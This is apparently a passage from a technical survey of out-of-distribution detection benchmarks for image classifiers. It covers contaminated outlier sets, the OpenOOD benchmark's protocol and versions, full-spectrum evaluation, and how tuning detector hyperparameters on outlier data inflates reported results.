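The next table gives the contamination that Bitterwolf and colleagues found and shows how much it affects results for EVA02-L, a large vision transformer. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested this network in 2026 on the full sets and on the cleaned samples. Each FPR95 is the lowest among 21 detectors. Species contains photographs of plants, animals and fungi. COOD, ImageNet-1K-OOD and 360OpenSet consist of ImageNet images from outside the 1,000 classes. ImageNet-1K-OOD is not the ImageNet-OOD described earlier.

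| Outlier set | Images showing an ImageNet-1K class | FPR95, full set | FPR95, cleaned sample | Images in cleaned sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% | 25.3% | 9.2% | 153 |
| Species | 57.0% | 40.2% | 15.1% | 172 |
| SSB-easy | 53.4% | 30.0% | 7.3% | 151 |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% | 33.1% | 24.0% | 208 |
| COOD | 38.2% | 13.8% | 9.0% | 212 |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | 32.1% | 48.2% | 35.7% | 235 |
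| 360OpenSet | 26.9% | 11.9% | 7.2% | 236 |
| Textures | 25.6% | 21.2% | 9.7% | 288 |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% | 18.0% | 12.3% | 309 |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 5.8% | 4.3% | 368 |
| iNaturalist | 2.5% | 1.2% | 0.5% | 383 |

The mean FPR95 falls from 22.6% to 12.2%. The true improvement may be somewhat smaller, because the cleaned samples are small and the lowest of 21 results on 151 images is probably partly luck.

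Cleaning also changes which sets look hard. SSB-easy and SSB-hard are only 3 points apart on the full sets, but SSB-hard is more than three times as hard as SSB-easy on the cleaned samples. Species looks harder than SSB-hard before cleaning and easier afterward.

Choosing the detector with the lowest FPR95 on a contaminated set also favours detectors that reject familiar images, as a comparison of the first two numeric columns shows. A perfect detector would have an FPR95 of about 56.5% on Places, but EVA02-L scored 25.3%. Since it accepted few true outliers, it must have rejected many images with familiar objects. Putting the Places figures into the formula gives $a\approx36\%$, but this is a rough estimate because the best detector differs between the full set and the cleaned sample.

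Bitterwolf and colleagues compared MSP and Mahalanobis on a vision transformer before and after removing images that showed ID objects from the outlier sets. FPR95 fell by 25.6 points for MSP and 33.2 for Mahalanobis on Species, and by 19.6 and 26.3 points on Places. Since the fall equals $c\,(a-f)$, the larger falls for Mahalanobis mean that it was better at separating the familiar images from the true outliers, and that contamination had understated its lead. For one strong detector on Species, more than 85% of the supposed false positives showed an ID object.

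### Building and checking NINCO

Bitterwolf and colleagues concluded that nobody can build a clean and difficult outlier set without checking the images by hand, because an automatic filter would already have to solve the detection problem. They built NINCO, short for "No ImageNet Class Objects", as follows:

1. They chose 64 classes, aiming for difficulty and variety. More than half (35) came from Species, seven from a food dataset, and the rest from other collections or new downloads.
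2. They compared each class with the ImageNet-1K class definitions, using WordNet, the iNaturalist taxonomy and Wikipedia. A class had to fall outside every keyword of every ImageNet label. They ruled out the Sumatran orangutan, for instance, because the ImageNet class has "orangutan" as a keyword, although its scientific name refers only to the Bornean species.
3. They inspected every image themselves instead of hiring annotators. As a reminder of the 1,000 classes, they displayed a vision transformer's five most likely labels beside each image.
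4. They removed an image if any ID object was even partly visible, if they were unsure, or if the outlier itself was missing. Photographs of animal tracks failed the last test.

The displayed labels may have introduced a small bias, because people are more likely to notice an object that the transformer has already named. Bitterwolf and colleagues also chose the classes deliberately, so an average over NINCO doesn't estimate the error on outliers in general. They recommend reporting results for each class and averaging FPR95 over the 64 classes, which gives every class the same weight.

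Some NINCO classes are very close to familiar ones. The best detector in the NINCO paper accepted 98% of the Galápagos fur seal images as familiar, and the network often confused them with the ImageNet class "sea lion". A network trained on the larger ImageNet-21K, which has a fur seal class, labelled 92% of these images correctly. The images can be told apart, so the high error is a failure of the detector.

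When Bitterwolf and colleagues moved from the older sets to NINCO, the best detector for one vision transformer changed from ViM to Mahalanobis. NINCO is cleaner than the older sets and also contains different classes, so this comparison does not separate the effects of the two differences.

They also supplied 17 "unit tests", each with 400 synthetic images. These include several kinds of noise, photographs with shuffled pixels, coloured stripes, and plain black, white or grey images like those a broken camera might produce. The images don't need to be checked for familiar objects. A detector fails a test if it accepts more than 10% of the images. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend reporting the number of failures separately, because an average would hide them. Even similar tests can give very different results. On a pretrained ConvNeXt, Mahalanobis accepted 2.8% of the images in a single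 random colour but all of the black ones.

### Outliers from inside ImageNet

The in-distribution images in ImageNet benchmarks also have labelling errors. ReImageNet, a 2026 project, relabelled all 50,000 validation images, and its annotators could not assign 2,597 of them to any of the 1,000 classes. Rozumnyi and colleagues built Fi-ImageNet-1k from those images.

Two annotators examined each image independently. They had a description from the language model GPT-5.4, the results of a reverse image search, the original label, and two lists of easily confused ImageNet classes, one from a vision-language model and one from ReImageNet's corrections. If they disagreed, a third annotator joined, and all three had to agree. An image counted as an outlier only if the annotators could name what it showed and saw no ImageNet object anywhere in it.

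| ReImageNet's verdict | Images | Confirmed outliers | Show an ImageNet class | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ImageNet class | 474 | 205 | 197 | 72 |
| Uncertain | 2,123 | 450 | 765 | 908 |
| Total | 2,597 | 655 | 962 | 980 |

The first row shows that hand labelling can miss familiar classes. ReImageNet's annotators judged that 474 images showed no ImageNet class, but a second check with more evidence found one in 197 of them (42%). Rozumnyi and colleagues returned the 962 images with familiar classes to the ID set and left out the 980 ambiguous ones.

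The 655 outliers cover 522 concepts. In 358 of them, the object is closely related to the original label, such as a tayra labelled "weasel" or a diesel locomotive labelled "electric locomotive". In the rest, the label is further off, such as "wool" for a cloudy sky. As with ImageNet-OOD, the outliers share ImageNet's collection process, which limits differences in style.

EVA02-L's best FPR95 on this set is 65.0%, compared with 16.9% on NINCO and 18.8% on ImageNet-OOD. Its best AUROC is 84.2%, compared with 96.7% on NINCO. The lowest FPR95 among 30 classifiers on this set is 64.4%.

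A test with vision-language models such as CLIP suggests that the labels are mostly correct. When Rozumnyi and colleagues added the correct names of the 522 outlier concepts to the ImageNet class names, the mean FPR95 of eight such models was 13.8%, compared with 77.8% using the best ordinary score for each model. No real system would have these names, but the result shows that most of the images are recognisable as something outside ImageNet.

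Every image is in the set because people once gave it a wrong ImageNet label. Confusing images are therefore heavily overrepresented, and the 65.0% error on this set is a poor guide to the error on outliers that a deployed system would typically meet. About 1.3% of the validation images turned out to be outliers, and people collected the training images in much the same way, so the training set may contain a similar share. If the networks learned from tayras labelled "weasel", a detector that accepts a tayra is partly reproducing its training data.

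The set has 655 images, so the 95% margin of error on FPR95 is a little under 4 points. That is much smaller than the 48-point gap to NINCO. But the two best detectors on each of the eight main networks are less than 3 points apart, so the set is too small to reliably show which is better.

Rozumnyi and colleagues picked the best of 21 detectors on the test images themselves. This makes 65.0% optimistic for anyone who must choose a detector in advance, so it doesn't weaken the claim that the set is difficult. The choice also hardly affects the comparison with NINCO, because the same detector, Mahalanobis++, was best on both sets. Mahalanobis++ scales the features to length one before computing the Mahalanobis score.

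### An outlier class that was in the training data

The opposite fault is to label a class OOD when the network learned it in training. The outlier set is then 100% contaminated. A perfect detector would treat the class as familiar, so its AUROC would be about 0.5.

In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) came across this fault while testing a detector on scanned documents. The detector switches off parts of a network's attention layers, records how the output features change, and computes a Mahalanobis distance from those changes. With memos as the outliers, its AUROC was 0.326, well below chance. Ordinary Mahalanobis and KNN scores also did poorly, at 0.555 and 0.634, but a linear classifier given the ID and OOD labels separated the memos perfectly.

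Memos were among the documents used to train the network and to fit the detectors. The detector correctly scored the memos in the outlier set as familiar. Its AUROC fell below 0.5 because it scored them as more typical than the held-out in-distribution documents.

Balachandran then deleted the memos from the training data and retrained the network with five random seeds. The same detector's mean AUROC rose to 0.911, while Mahalanobis reached 0.937 and KNN 0.924. Leaving each of three other document classes out of training in turn gave AUROCs between 0.818 and 0.891.

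The contrast between the two kinds of classifier suggests that a leak is likely if a classifier with access to the labels separates the supposed outliers almost perfectly, but the best ordinary detector stays below an AUROC of 0.65. Checking this doesn't require retraining the network. Balachandran tested the rule on image networks in 20 deliberately leaked settings and 32 clean ones. It caught 18 of the leaks and raised one false alarm. The settings share four networks and two CIFAR datasets, so they are not independent trials.

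The leak does not appear to be common in standard benchmarks. Among 24 widely used dataset pairs, the rule flagged only CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, and Balachandran attributes that flag to the difficulty of the pair. The faulty split was not part of the published method under test, whose own evaluation had held its outlier class out of training. The study is a single-author preprint, but its retraining experiment strongly supports its explanation of the 0.326.

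Pretraining can also expose a network to outlier classes. Many ImageNet classifiers, including EVA02-L, are pretrained on ImageNet-21K, which includes bagpipes and scissors, two of the classes NINCO uses as outliers. Bitterwolf and colleagues checked whether pretraining helped more on the NINCO classes that overlap with ImageNet-21K and found no substantial difference. The overlap could matter more for ImageNet-OOD because all of its images come from ImageNet-21K, so a pretrained network may have seen the same photographs with their correct labels.

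## How the OpenOOD benchmark works

OpenOOD is a public collection of datasets, trained networks and evaluation code that lets researchers test detectors under the same conditions. Yang and colleagues released the first version in 2022, and Zhang and colleagues released version 1.5 in June 2023.

### Comparisons before OpenOOD

Zhang and colleagues charted the datasets used in more than 100 papers from the main machine learning and computer vision conferences and found no consistent pattern. Two papers could both report an average for CIFAR-10 but use different outliers. Yang and colleagues say that some papers reported results only on datasets where their method did well. Papers that used the same datasets could still crop or resize the images differently.

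Some popular outlier sets were also too easy. Images in the resized versions of TinyImageNet and LSUN contain visible resizing artifacts, so a detector can identify them by the artifacts instead of the objects. ODIN's early results included these sets. ODIN's constants were also tuned on images from each test outlier set, which makes results look better than they would be on unknown outliers. Zhang and colleagues found the same practice in other papers.

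Researchers in open-set recognition studied almost the same problem as out-of-distribution detection, but with different tests. They usually split one dataset by class, for instance training on six CIFAR-10 classes and using the other four as outliers. This keeps the image style constant, but it leaves few classes to train on and produces a non-standard classifier. Researchers in the two fields rarely compared their methods with each other's.

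### One score from start to finish

The following steps show how KNN, the nearest-neighbour score, gets its CIFAR-10 result in version 1.5.

1. All 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images serve to train the classifier. Of the 10,000 test images, 9,000 are for the final test and 1,000 are for validation.
2. Zhang and colleagues trained three ResNet-18 networks independently, for 100 passes through the data with the ordinary classification loss. Anyone can download them, so a researcher with a new post-hoc score doesn't need to train anything. Their mean accuracy is 95.06%.
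3. KNN needs a value for $k$. The OOD validation set has 1,000 TinyImageNet images from 20 categories that do not occur in the test outliers. The code tries several values of $k$ and keeps the one with the highest AUROC between these images and the 1,000 ID validation images.
4. KNN stores the features of the training images. The code then scores the 9,000 ID test images and the images in six outlier sets.
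5. For each outlier set, the code computes AUROC, AUPR and FPR95.
6. The near-OOD result is the plain mean over the two near sets, and the far-OOD result is the plain mean over the four far sets.
7. The code repeats this for the other two networks. KNN's published AUROC is 90.64% (±0.20) on near-OOD and 92.96% (±0.14) on far-OOD, where the second number is the standard deviation over the three networks.

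A user needs only a few lines of code for the scoring steps, because the evaluator downloads the test images itself. For a network `net` with its image preprocessing function, the call looks like this:

```
evaluator = Evaluator(net, id_name='cifar10',
    preprocessor=preprocess, postprocessor_name='knn')
metrics = evaluator.eval_ood()
```

For ImageNet-1K, the benchmark instead uses pretrained networks from the torchvision library. There is only one of each, so the results have no standard deviation. The validation set has 5,000 ImageNet images and the images held out from OpenImage-O, which is also one of the far-OOD test sets.

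The search for constants is off by default, according to the project's instructions, and researchers can change the list of values it tries. *Image based Outlier Synthesis* (Regmi, 2026) used OpenOOD's validation outliers but, in one group of tests, tried seven sizes of ODIN's pixel shift instead of the two OpenOOD specifies. Two papers can therefore report different results for ODIN on the same benchmark.

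**Combining the groups.** Some papers reduce the near and far results to one number. Gursoy and Mansard (2026), in *TriScore*, average the two group means and describe this as the OpenOOD convention. On ImageNet-1K, each of the two near sets then has a weight of 1/4 and each of the three far sets has a weight of 1/6. The choice of weights matters for MSP and KNN on a ResNet-50:

| AUROC on ImageNet-1K | MSP | KNN |
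|---|---|---|
| Near-OOD (mean of 2 sets) | 76.02% | 71.10% |
| Far-OOD (mean of 3 sets) | 85.23% | 90.18% |
| Mean of the two groups | 80.63% | 80.64% |
| Mean of all five sets | 81.55% | 82.55% |

MSP and KNN tie if the groups have equal weight, and KNN leads by a point if the datasets have equal weight. Readers can't see from either average that MSP is about five points better than KNN on one group and five points worse on the other.

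### From version 1 to version 1.5

Besides OOD detection, the first version had tests for open-set recognition and for anomaly detection, such as finding scratches on factory parts. Version 1.5 focuses on OOD detection for image classifiers and has stricter rules.

| | Version 1 (2022) | Version 1.5 (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 9, of which 4 for OOD detection | 6, all for OOD detection |
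| ID datasets for OOD detection | MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet-1K | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet-200, ImageNet-1K |
| Methods | 35 | 40 |
| Training runs per method | 1 | 3, except on ImageNet-1K |
| Positive class | ID images | Outliers |
| Outliers for training | Classes overlapped with the test outliers | Separate classes |

ImageNet-200 is a subset of ImageNet-1K with 200 classes, which makes experiments cheaper. Its outlier sets are the same as those for ImageNet-1K.

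The last row of the table covers methods that train the classifier on outliers as well. If the same outlier classes appear in the test set, the task becomes ordinary supervised classification, and a good result is little evidence that the method can detect unknown classes. For the CIFAR benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues built a training set of outliers from 597 ImageNet classes that appear in none of the test sets.

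The change of positive class also changes what FPR95 measures, which can easily cause confusion. *RankOOD* (Denipitiyage, Karunanayake and colleagues, 2025) compares its method with 34 others in the OpenOOD environment but describes FPR95 with ID images as the positive class. If its figures come from the version 1.5 evaluator, this description does not match them.

As of June 2026, version 1.5 was still the latest release in the OpenOOD repository, which Yang and colleagues maintain. Zhang and colleagues had planned a version 2 that would include object detection, segmentation and text. The code has continued to grow, and the repository now lists more than 60 methods. To add a method to the leaderboard, researchers open a request in the repository and fill in a template.

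The OpenOOD leaderboard has a separate table for each of the six benchmarks. In January 2026, its home page, *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), still described 40 methods, and its only news item was the June 2023 launch.

### Reading the near-OOD results

The table gives near-OOD AUROC for five post-hoc scores in version 1.5. The CIFAR networks are ResNet-18s, and the ImageNet-1K network is a ResNet-50.

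| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.03% (±0.25) | 80.27% (±0.11) | 76.02% |
| Energy | 87.58% (±0.46) | 80.91% (±0.08) | 75.89% |
| Mahalanobis, last layer | 84.20% (±2.40) | 58.69% (±0.09) | 55.44% |
| Mahalanobis, several layers | 60.43% (±0.26) | 46.31% (±0.24) | 49.67% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 89.80% (±0.28) | 80.15% (±0.11) | 76.99% |

The first entry is MSP's average over CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. The ±0.25 means that retraining the network usually changes the result by a fraction of a point.

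The detector has an AUROC of 88% but an FPR95 of 48.17% (±3.92) on the same test, so it may be less practical than its AUROC suggests. Since outliers are the positive class, it would have to reject almost half of ordinary CIFAR-10 images to catch 95% of the outliers. The standard deviation of FPR95 is about 16 times that of AUROC, because a few familiar-looking outliers set the threshold.

Mahalanobis scores 84.20% on CIFAR-10 but only 58.69% on CIFAR-100, and chance is 50%. The standard deviation on CIFAR-100 is only 0.09, so one bad training run doesn't explain the low score. Results vary much more on CIFAR-10, where the standard deviation is 2.40.

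The version with several layers detected 96.42% of SVHN images, which show house numbers, in the paper that introduced it. In OpenOOD, it does worse than the simple version on all three benchmarks and falls below chance on two. These results don't contradict each other, because the original test used easier outliers and separately chosen constants and layer weights. But they show that a good result on house numbers is weak evidence that a method will detect outliers that resemble the training classes.

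Relative Mahalanobis recovers most of the loss. It fits one more Gaussian to all the training features, ignoring their classes, and subtracts the distance to that Gaussian from the distance to the nearest class. On CIFAR-100 this raises AUROC from 58.69% to 80.15%. The subtraction probably helps because it removes the part of the ordinary Mahalanobis distance, often a large one, that comes from directions unrelated to any particular class.

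### Full-spectrum evaluation

In the standard benchmarks, every ID test image comes from the same source as the training images. Full-spectrum evaluation adds covariate-shifted images of the same classes to the ID side, and the detector must accept them too. The outlier sets stay the same. For ImageNet-1K, version 1.5 adds

- 10,000 images from ImageNet-C, drawn evenly from 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths,
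- all 30,000 images of ImageNet-R,
- ImageNet-V2, about 10,000 new photographs collected to match the original ImageNet.

On ImageNet-1K, near-OOD AUROC drops by more than 10 points for most methods. The following table includes two scores not yet mentioned. SHE compares an image's features with a stored template for each class, and GradNorm uses the size of a gradient in the last layer. MOS is a training method that sorts the classes into groups and classifies in two stages.

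| Method | Near-OOD AUROC, standard | Near-OOD AUROC, full-spectrum | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76.02% | 60.79% | 15.2 |
| SHE | 73.78% | 61.21% | 12.6 |
| GradNorm | 72.96% | 62.70% | 10.3 |
| MOS | 72.85% | 66.17% | 6.7 |

The ranking of the four methods reverses from the standard test to the full-spectrum test, with MSP dropping from first to last and MOS rising from last to first.

The full-spectrum figures understate how badly the detectors treat the shifted images, because the ordinary images are still in the average. About 45,000 of the 95,000 ID images are ordinary and the rest are shifted. AUROC is an average over pairs, so for MSP

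$$60.79\%\approx\frac{45}{95}\times76.02\%+\frac{50}{95}\times A$$

where $A$ is the AUROC of the shifted images alone against the outliers. Solving this gives about 47%. MSP is therefore slightly more likely to treat a new object as familiar than a drawing or a blurred photograph of a known one. This agrees with the 48.0% that MSP scored when ImageNet-R was tested against ImageNet-OOD.

Zhang and colleagues give two reasons why detectors should accept altered images of known classes, such as a blurry photo of a dog. First, a person sorting pictures of dogs and cars would not call the blurry dog unknown. Second, if the system rejects the photo, it gets no benefit from a classifier that could have recognised it.

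The second reason is weaker for a network that usually gets the shifted images wrong. The ResNet-50 classifies 76.18% of ordinary images correctly and 54.35% of the full-spectrum mixture, which implies about 35% of the shifted images. If a detector accepted all the shifted images, the user would receive a wrong label for nearly two in three. Full-spectrum AUROC is therefore a poor measure of whether the whole system gives reliable answers, though it is a good measure of whether a detector responds only to new classes.

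A full-spectrum result should also name its datasets, because OpenOOD's list has changed without a new version number. The project page listed the three sets above for ImageNet-1K in 2024, and by 2026 it also listed a fourth, ImageNet-ES.

### Post-hoc scores and training methods

Zhang and colleagues concluded that no method is best everywhere, that changes to training work best on small datasets, and that post-hoc scores work best on large ones. The evidence is clearest at the two extremes, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-1K. On CIFAR-10, the best post-hoc score for near-OOD detection is KNN, at 90.64%. Five training methods do better, and three of them use no outliers in training. The best two of those three are RotPred (92.68%), which also trains the network to recognise how far an image has been rotated, and LogitNorm (92.33%), which keeps the logits at a fixed length during training. On ImageNet-1K,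 the post-hoc score ASH is best on both near-OOD (78.17%) and far-OOD (95.74%), while the best results for training methods are 76.52% and 92.18%.

The pattern is less clear in between. On CIFAR-100 near-OOD, RotPred (76.43%) is almost four points behind MSP. VOS, which creates artificial outliers in feature space during training, reaches 80.93%, about the same as the energy score.

The ImageNet comparison also gave training methods less favourable conditions. Where no official network existed, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned an already trained ResNet-50 for 30 passes at a low learning rate instead of training a new one. They lacked the computing power to run CSI, VOS and NPOS on ImageNet-1K. They suggest that these methods may need larger networks or longer training. The results therefore support using post-hoc scores when computing power is limited, but they don't show that changing the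 training is ineffective on large datasets.

Training with real outliers helped mainly when the test outliers resembled them. Outlier Exposure, which trains the classifier to be unsure about a set of example outliers, reached 88.30% on CIFAR-100 near-OOD, compared with 80.27% for MSP. One of the two near-OOD test sets is TinyImageNet, and the training outliers come from similar ImageNet classes. On far-OOD, where the images are digits, textures and scenes, Outlier Exposure reached 81.41%, while relative Mahalanobis reached 82.92% without training on outliers.

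### PyTorch-OOD

PyTorch-OOD, a Python library from 2022, also implements detectors and supplies test data. Zhang and colleagues counted 19 methods in it in May 2023, compared with 40 in OpenOOD. They object that it still included the resized TinyImageNet and LSUN images, as well as ImageNet-O, which is biased against the network and score used to build it. The first version of OpenOOD also included ImageNet-O.

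The two projects also define outliers differently. PyTorch-OOD counted ImageNet-R and ImageNet-C as outliers, so a detector that rejected every sketch of a zebra got a better result. The same behaviour lowers the result in OpenOOD's full-spectrum test. Someone who wants to flag any unusual input may prefer PyTorch-OOD's definition, but results from the two projects cannot be compared. This account comes from a competing project and describes PyTorch-OOD as it was in 2023.

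### What sharing the benchmark achieves

Shared data and code have made results repeatable. In 2026, Gursoy and Mansard ran the OpenOOD code on the torchvision ResNet-50. Their average AUROC matches the 2023 results to within rounding for all ten scores that both report. Because the networks, images and code were the same, this shows only that other researchers can reproduce the numbers, which was often impossible when each paper had its own setup.

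Shared test data doesn't make every comparison fair, however. Denipitiyage and colleagues trained their CIFAR networks for 500 passes through the data, compared with 100 for OpenOOD's standard networks. A reader can't tell from the final AUROC how much of a gain comes from the method rather than the longer training.

The main results also use only two backbones, ResNet-18 for three of the ID datasets and ResNet-50 for the fourth, with two transformers as a supplement. *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out of distribution Detection* (Xiong, 2025) found that, for the same architecture, torchvision's newer weights classify ImageNet more accurately than the older ones but detect outliers less well. OpenOOD's example uses the older weights.

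OpenOOD gives each dataset equal weight in the average, even if the dataset has faults. SSB-hard counts for half of the near-OOD average on ImageNet, and Bitterwolf and colleagues found an object from an ImageNet class in 41.6% of the images they checked from it. A detector that scored those images like ordinary ID images and made no other mistakes would have an AUROC of about 79% on SSB-hard. Even with a perfect result on NINCO, its near-OOD average would be about 90%.

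Researchers have used the same test sets since 2023, and several of the sets are much older. Separate validation outliers keep researchers from tuning constants on the test images, but researchers can still try ten ideas and publish the one with the best test results. Later researchers then build on the ideas that did well on those images. As a result, leaderboard scores could rise faster than performance on new outliers. Measuring the difference would require collecting new outlier sets and rerunning the published methods with their constants unchanged.

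## Tuning scores on outlier data

A post-hoc score doesn't change the classifier's weights, but many of these scores have hyperparameters. Tuning them on outliers can make the test result overestimate the score's performance on outliers from a new source. The size of the overestimate depends on the outliers used for tuning and on how much the score can adapt to them.

### Constants and where their values come from

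Unlike MSP, the maximum logit and the energy score, the scores below have hyperparameters to tune. VRA and PLF are similar to ReAct but reshape the feature values more freely.

| Score | Constants | What they control |
|---|---|---|
| ODIN | temperature $T$, perturbation size $\varepsilon$ | how flat the softmax is, and how far each pixel moves |
| KNN | $k$ | which neighbour's distance becomes the score |
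| ReAct | clipping percentile | where the cap on feature values sits |
| ASH | pruning percentile | how many feature values become zero |
| VRA | three numbers | which low values become zero, how much to add to middle values, where to cap high ones |
| PLF | seven numbers | the shape of a piecewise linear curve applied to every feature value |

Researchers set such constants in four main ways.

- **On the test outliers.** They try many values and keep the one with the best test result. This shows the most a score could achieve. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, did it deliberately for four rival scores, including KNN and ReAct, to give the rivals an advantage over their own.
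- **On held-out images of the same outlier dataset.** No image serves for both tuning and testing, but the tuning images come from the same source as the test images.
- **On a separate OOD validation set.** They choose the constants once and use them for every test set, as OpenOOD does.
- **Without outliers.** They use only ID data, or artificial outliers such as noise images.

People also copy a hyperparameter value from the paper that introduced the score, but that value can work poorly on a different network. Lee and Kang studied a Mahalanobis-type score with one constant, which weights a variance term. For two ResNet-50s that differ only in their training recipe, the best values of this constant for detecting OpenImage-O were 0.0761 and 0.0073. Hyperparameters set as percentiles should transfer better, because they adjust to the range of each network's features.

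### ODIN and the original Mahalanobis detector

ODIN tunes its two constants on 1,000 images from each outlier set. Two constants are too few to memorise those images, so there was little risk of ordinary overfitting. But the tuning relied on knowing which kind of outlier to expect, which the user of a deployed system does not know.

The original Mahalanobis detector has more parameters to tune, with one weight for each layer it uses. These weights were fitted by regression on ID and OOD images, separately for each outlier dataset. Using the detector as tested would therefore require knowing which outlier dataset an OOD image comes from. The paper that introduced the detector also proposes a version that needs no outliers and tunes on adversarial examples, which are ID images with small pixel changes that mislead the classifier.

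Macêdo, Ren and colleagues (2019), in *Entropic Out-of-Distribution Detection*, object that tuning the temperature of a trained network requires OOD or adversarial examples and commonly gives overoptimistic estimates of performance. They cite earlier work for this and don't measure the effect themselves. They consider adversarial examples more realistic, and accept only that kind of tuning for the methods they compare with their own. They instead change the training loss so that nothing needs tuning afterwards. On a DenseNet for CIFAR-10 with SVHN as the outliers, this raised AUROC from 86.6% for MSP to 96.6%, but it requires training a new network.

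ODIN's later results fit the objection to tuning on outlier data. ODIN clearly beat MSP in its own paper, but it does worse than MSP on CIFAR-10 in OpenOOD, where its constants are chosen once on a validation set. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Park, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reprints the OpenOOD figures, in which ODIN has an average AUROC of 86.26% across all outlier sets and MSP has 89.83%. OpenOOD also uses different networks and outliers from the ODIN paper, so the tuning may explain only part of the reversal.

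### Holding out a whole dataset

Lee and Kang isolated the effect of tuning by keeping the test images fixed and changing only the outliers used for the fit. In one example, the target was Textures.

1. Split the ID evaluation images into halves A and B, and split every outlier dataset in half too.
2. Fit the detector on A and the first half of Textures. Measure its AUROC on B against the second half of Textures. This is the usual check.
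3. Fit it again on A and the first halves of all the other outlier datasets. Measure it on the same images as before, B and the second half of Textures. This is the hold-out-dataset protocol.
4. Subtract the second AUROC from the first. Do the same with every other dataset as the target, and average the differences.

The average, called the inflation, is the part of the reported result that depends on having had examples from the test dataset. The experiments used OpenOOD's outlier sets, 11 public ImageNet classifiers, and six architectures trained for the study on CIFAR-100 with three random seeds each.

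A fitted gain needs something untuned to compare it with. For this they introduced VarRatio, which has no constants. Let $d_c(x)$ be the squared Mahalanobis distance from an image to the mean of class $c$, after scaling the feature vector to length one. With the sign that makes familiar images score high, VarRatio is

$$\ln \mathrm{Var}_c\,d_c(x)-\ln \min_c d_c(x)$$

A familiar image is close to one class and far from most others, so its smallest distance is low and its distances vary a lot. VarRatio had a higher AUROC than Mahalanobis++ on 16 of the 17 networks, so it is a strong baseline.

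The table gives AUROC for some of the fits. The "summary numbers" are 13 quantities such as the smallest class distance, the energy and the gap between the top two logits.

| What was fitted | Fitted numbers | ImageNet, reported | ImageNet, held out | CIFAR-100, reported | CIFAR-100, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (VarRatio) | 0 | 89.13% | 89.13% | 80.84% | 80.84% |
| One constant, on OpenOOD's validation set | 1 | 89.40% | 89.41% | 80.74% | 80.73% |
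| One constant, on the target dataset | 1 | 89.91% | 89.39% | 82.28% | 80.75% |
| Linear fit on 13 summary numbers | 13 | 92.09% | 90.15% | 85.23% | 80.42% |
| Neural network on the same 13 | about 140,000 | 93.37% | 89.84% | 87.62% | 79.77% |
| Linear fit on all the features | about 1,000 | 98.91% | 91.65% | 94.51% | 74.70% |

On ImageNet, the linear fit on the features gains 9.8 points over VarRatio, but only 2.5 points when the target dataset is held out. On CIFAR-100, the reported gain is 13.7 points, but the held-out result is 6.1 points worse than fitting nothing.

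The loss looks even larger in FPR95, measured here as the share of outliers accepted. On ImageNet, the linear fit's FPR95 rises from a reported 4.98% to 35.32% when the dataset is held out, which is still below VarRatio's 41.70%. On CIFAR-100, it rises from 26.20% to 79.84%, above VarRatio's 72.72%.

Choosing one constant on OpenOOD's validation set does not inflate results on average. For the "held out" result in that row, Lee and Kang chose the constant on the other test sets instead, and the result hardly changed. On ImageNet, no network's result changed by more than 0.28 points. However, OpenOOD takes its validation images from one of the test datasets, so an average over five or six sets could hide a small advantage on that one. The constant also gained almost nothing over VarRatio, so the row is better evidence that this kind of tuning is harmless than that it is useful.

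Most scores in the OpenOOD tables have one tunable constant or none, so this result supports the way the benchmark tunes them. It is less reassuring for detectors that combine several scores. Lee and Kang did not test the original Mahalanobis detector, but they did test a linear fit of similar size on four of their summary numbers, and it inflated AUROC by 1.2 points on ImageNet and 2.5 on CIFAR-100.

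### Why a fit can learn the dataset

A detector fitted to separate ImageNet photographs from half of the Textures dataset can use any difference between them, such as close-up framing, the lack of a background, or a resemblance to the ImageNet class "honeycomb". Nothing in the fitting data penalises it for treating "looks like Textures" as "belongs to no known class". The other half of Textures has the same properties, so the detector does well when tested on it. It may do worse on plant photographs from iNaturalist, which lack them.

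This differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a model with too many parameters memorises single images. Lee and Kang kept the 13 summary numbers as input and increased the number of fitted parameters from 13 to about 540,000. The held-out AUROC on ImageNet barely changed, from 90.15% to 89.81%, while the reported AUROC rose by 1.3 points. Changing the input had a far larger effect than adding parameters.

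For a linear score, geometry gives the size of the effect. Rescale the features so that ID images vary equally in every direction. Let $\Delta_t$ be the arrow from the average ID image to the average image of outlier set $t$, and let $\theta_t$ be the angle between this arrow and the average arrow of the other outlier sets. The best direction for detecting set $t$ is $\Delta_t$ itself, which separates the two averages by $\lVert\Delta_t\rVert$ standard deviations. A fit on the other sets uses their average direction instead, and achieves only $\lVert\Delta_t\rVert\cos\theta_t$. The loss is

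$$\lVert\Delta_t\rVert\,(1-\cos\theta_t)$$

If all outlier sets lay in the same direction, the cosine would be 1 and there would be no loss. For the 13 summary numbers, the average length is 1.61 and the average cosine is 0.891, which gives a predicted loss of about 0.18. The measured loss was 0.17. For 13 random directions in feature space, the length is only 0.55, but the cosine is 0.403, which gives a predicted loss of about 0.33. The measured loss was 0.41. The formula is approximate because it assumes that outliers are spread out in the same way as ID images, but its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.973 with the measured losses across 274 combinations of input and network.

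The angle is large because of information about which class an image is close to. Lee and Kang showed this with two fits that both used an image's squared length and its distances to all the class means. One fit received the distances in class order, and the other received them sorted by size, which hides which distance belongs to which class. On ImageNet, the inflation was 8.33 points with the unsorted distances and 3.11 with the sorted ones. On CIFAR-100, it was 16.83 and 6.83. Inflation was higher with the unsorted distances on all 17 networks. Outliers from different datasets tend to lie near different classes, so a rule such as "close to honeycomb" does not carry over to other datasets, while a rule such as "not very close to any class" does.

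A fit can be useful even if its results are inflated. On ImageNet, the unsorted list had the higher held-out AUROC, 90.11% against 88.94%, although the order changed under some other fitting methods. On CIFAR-100, it trailed by about four points.

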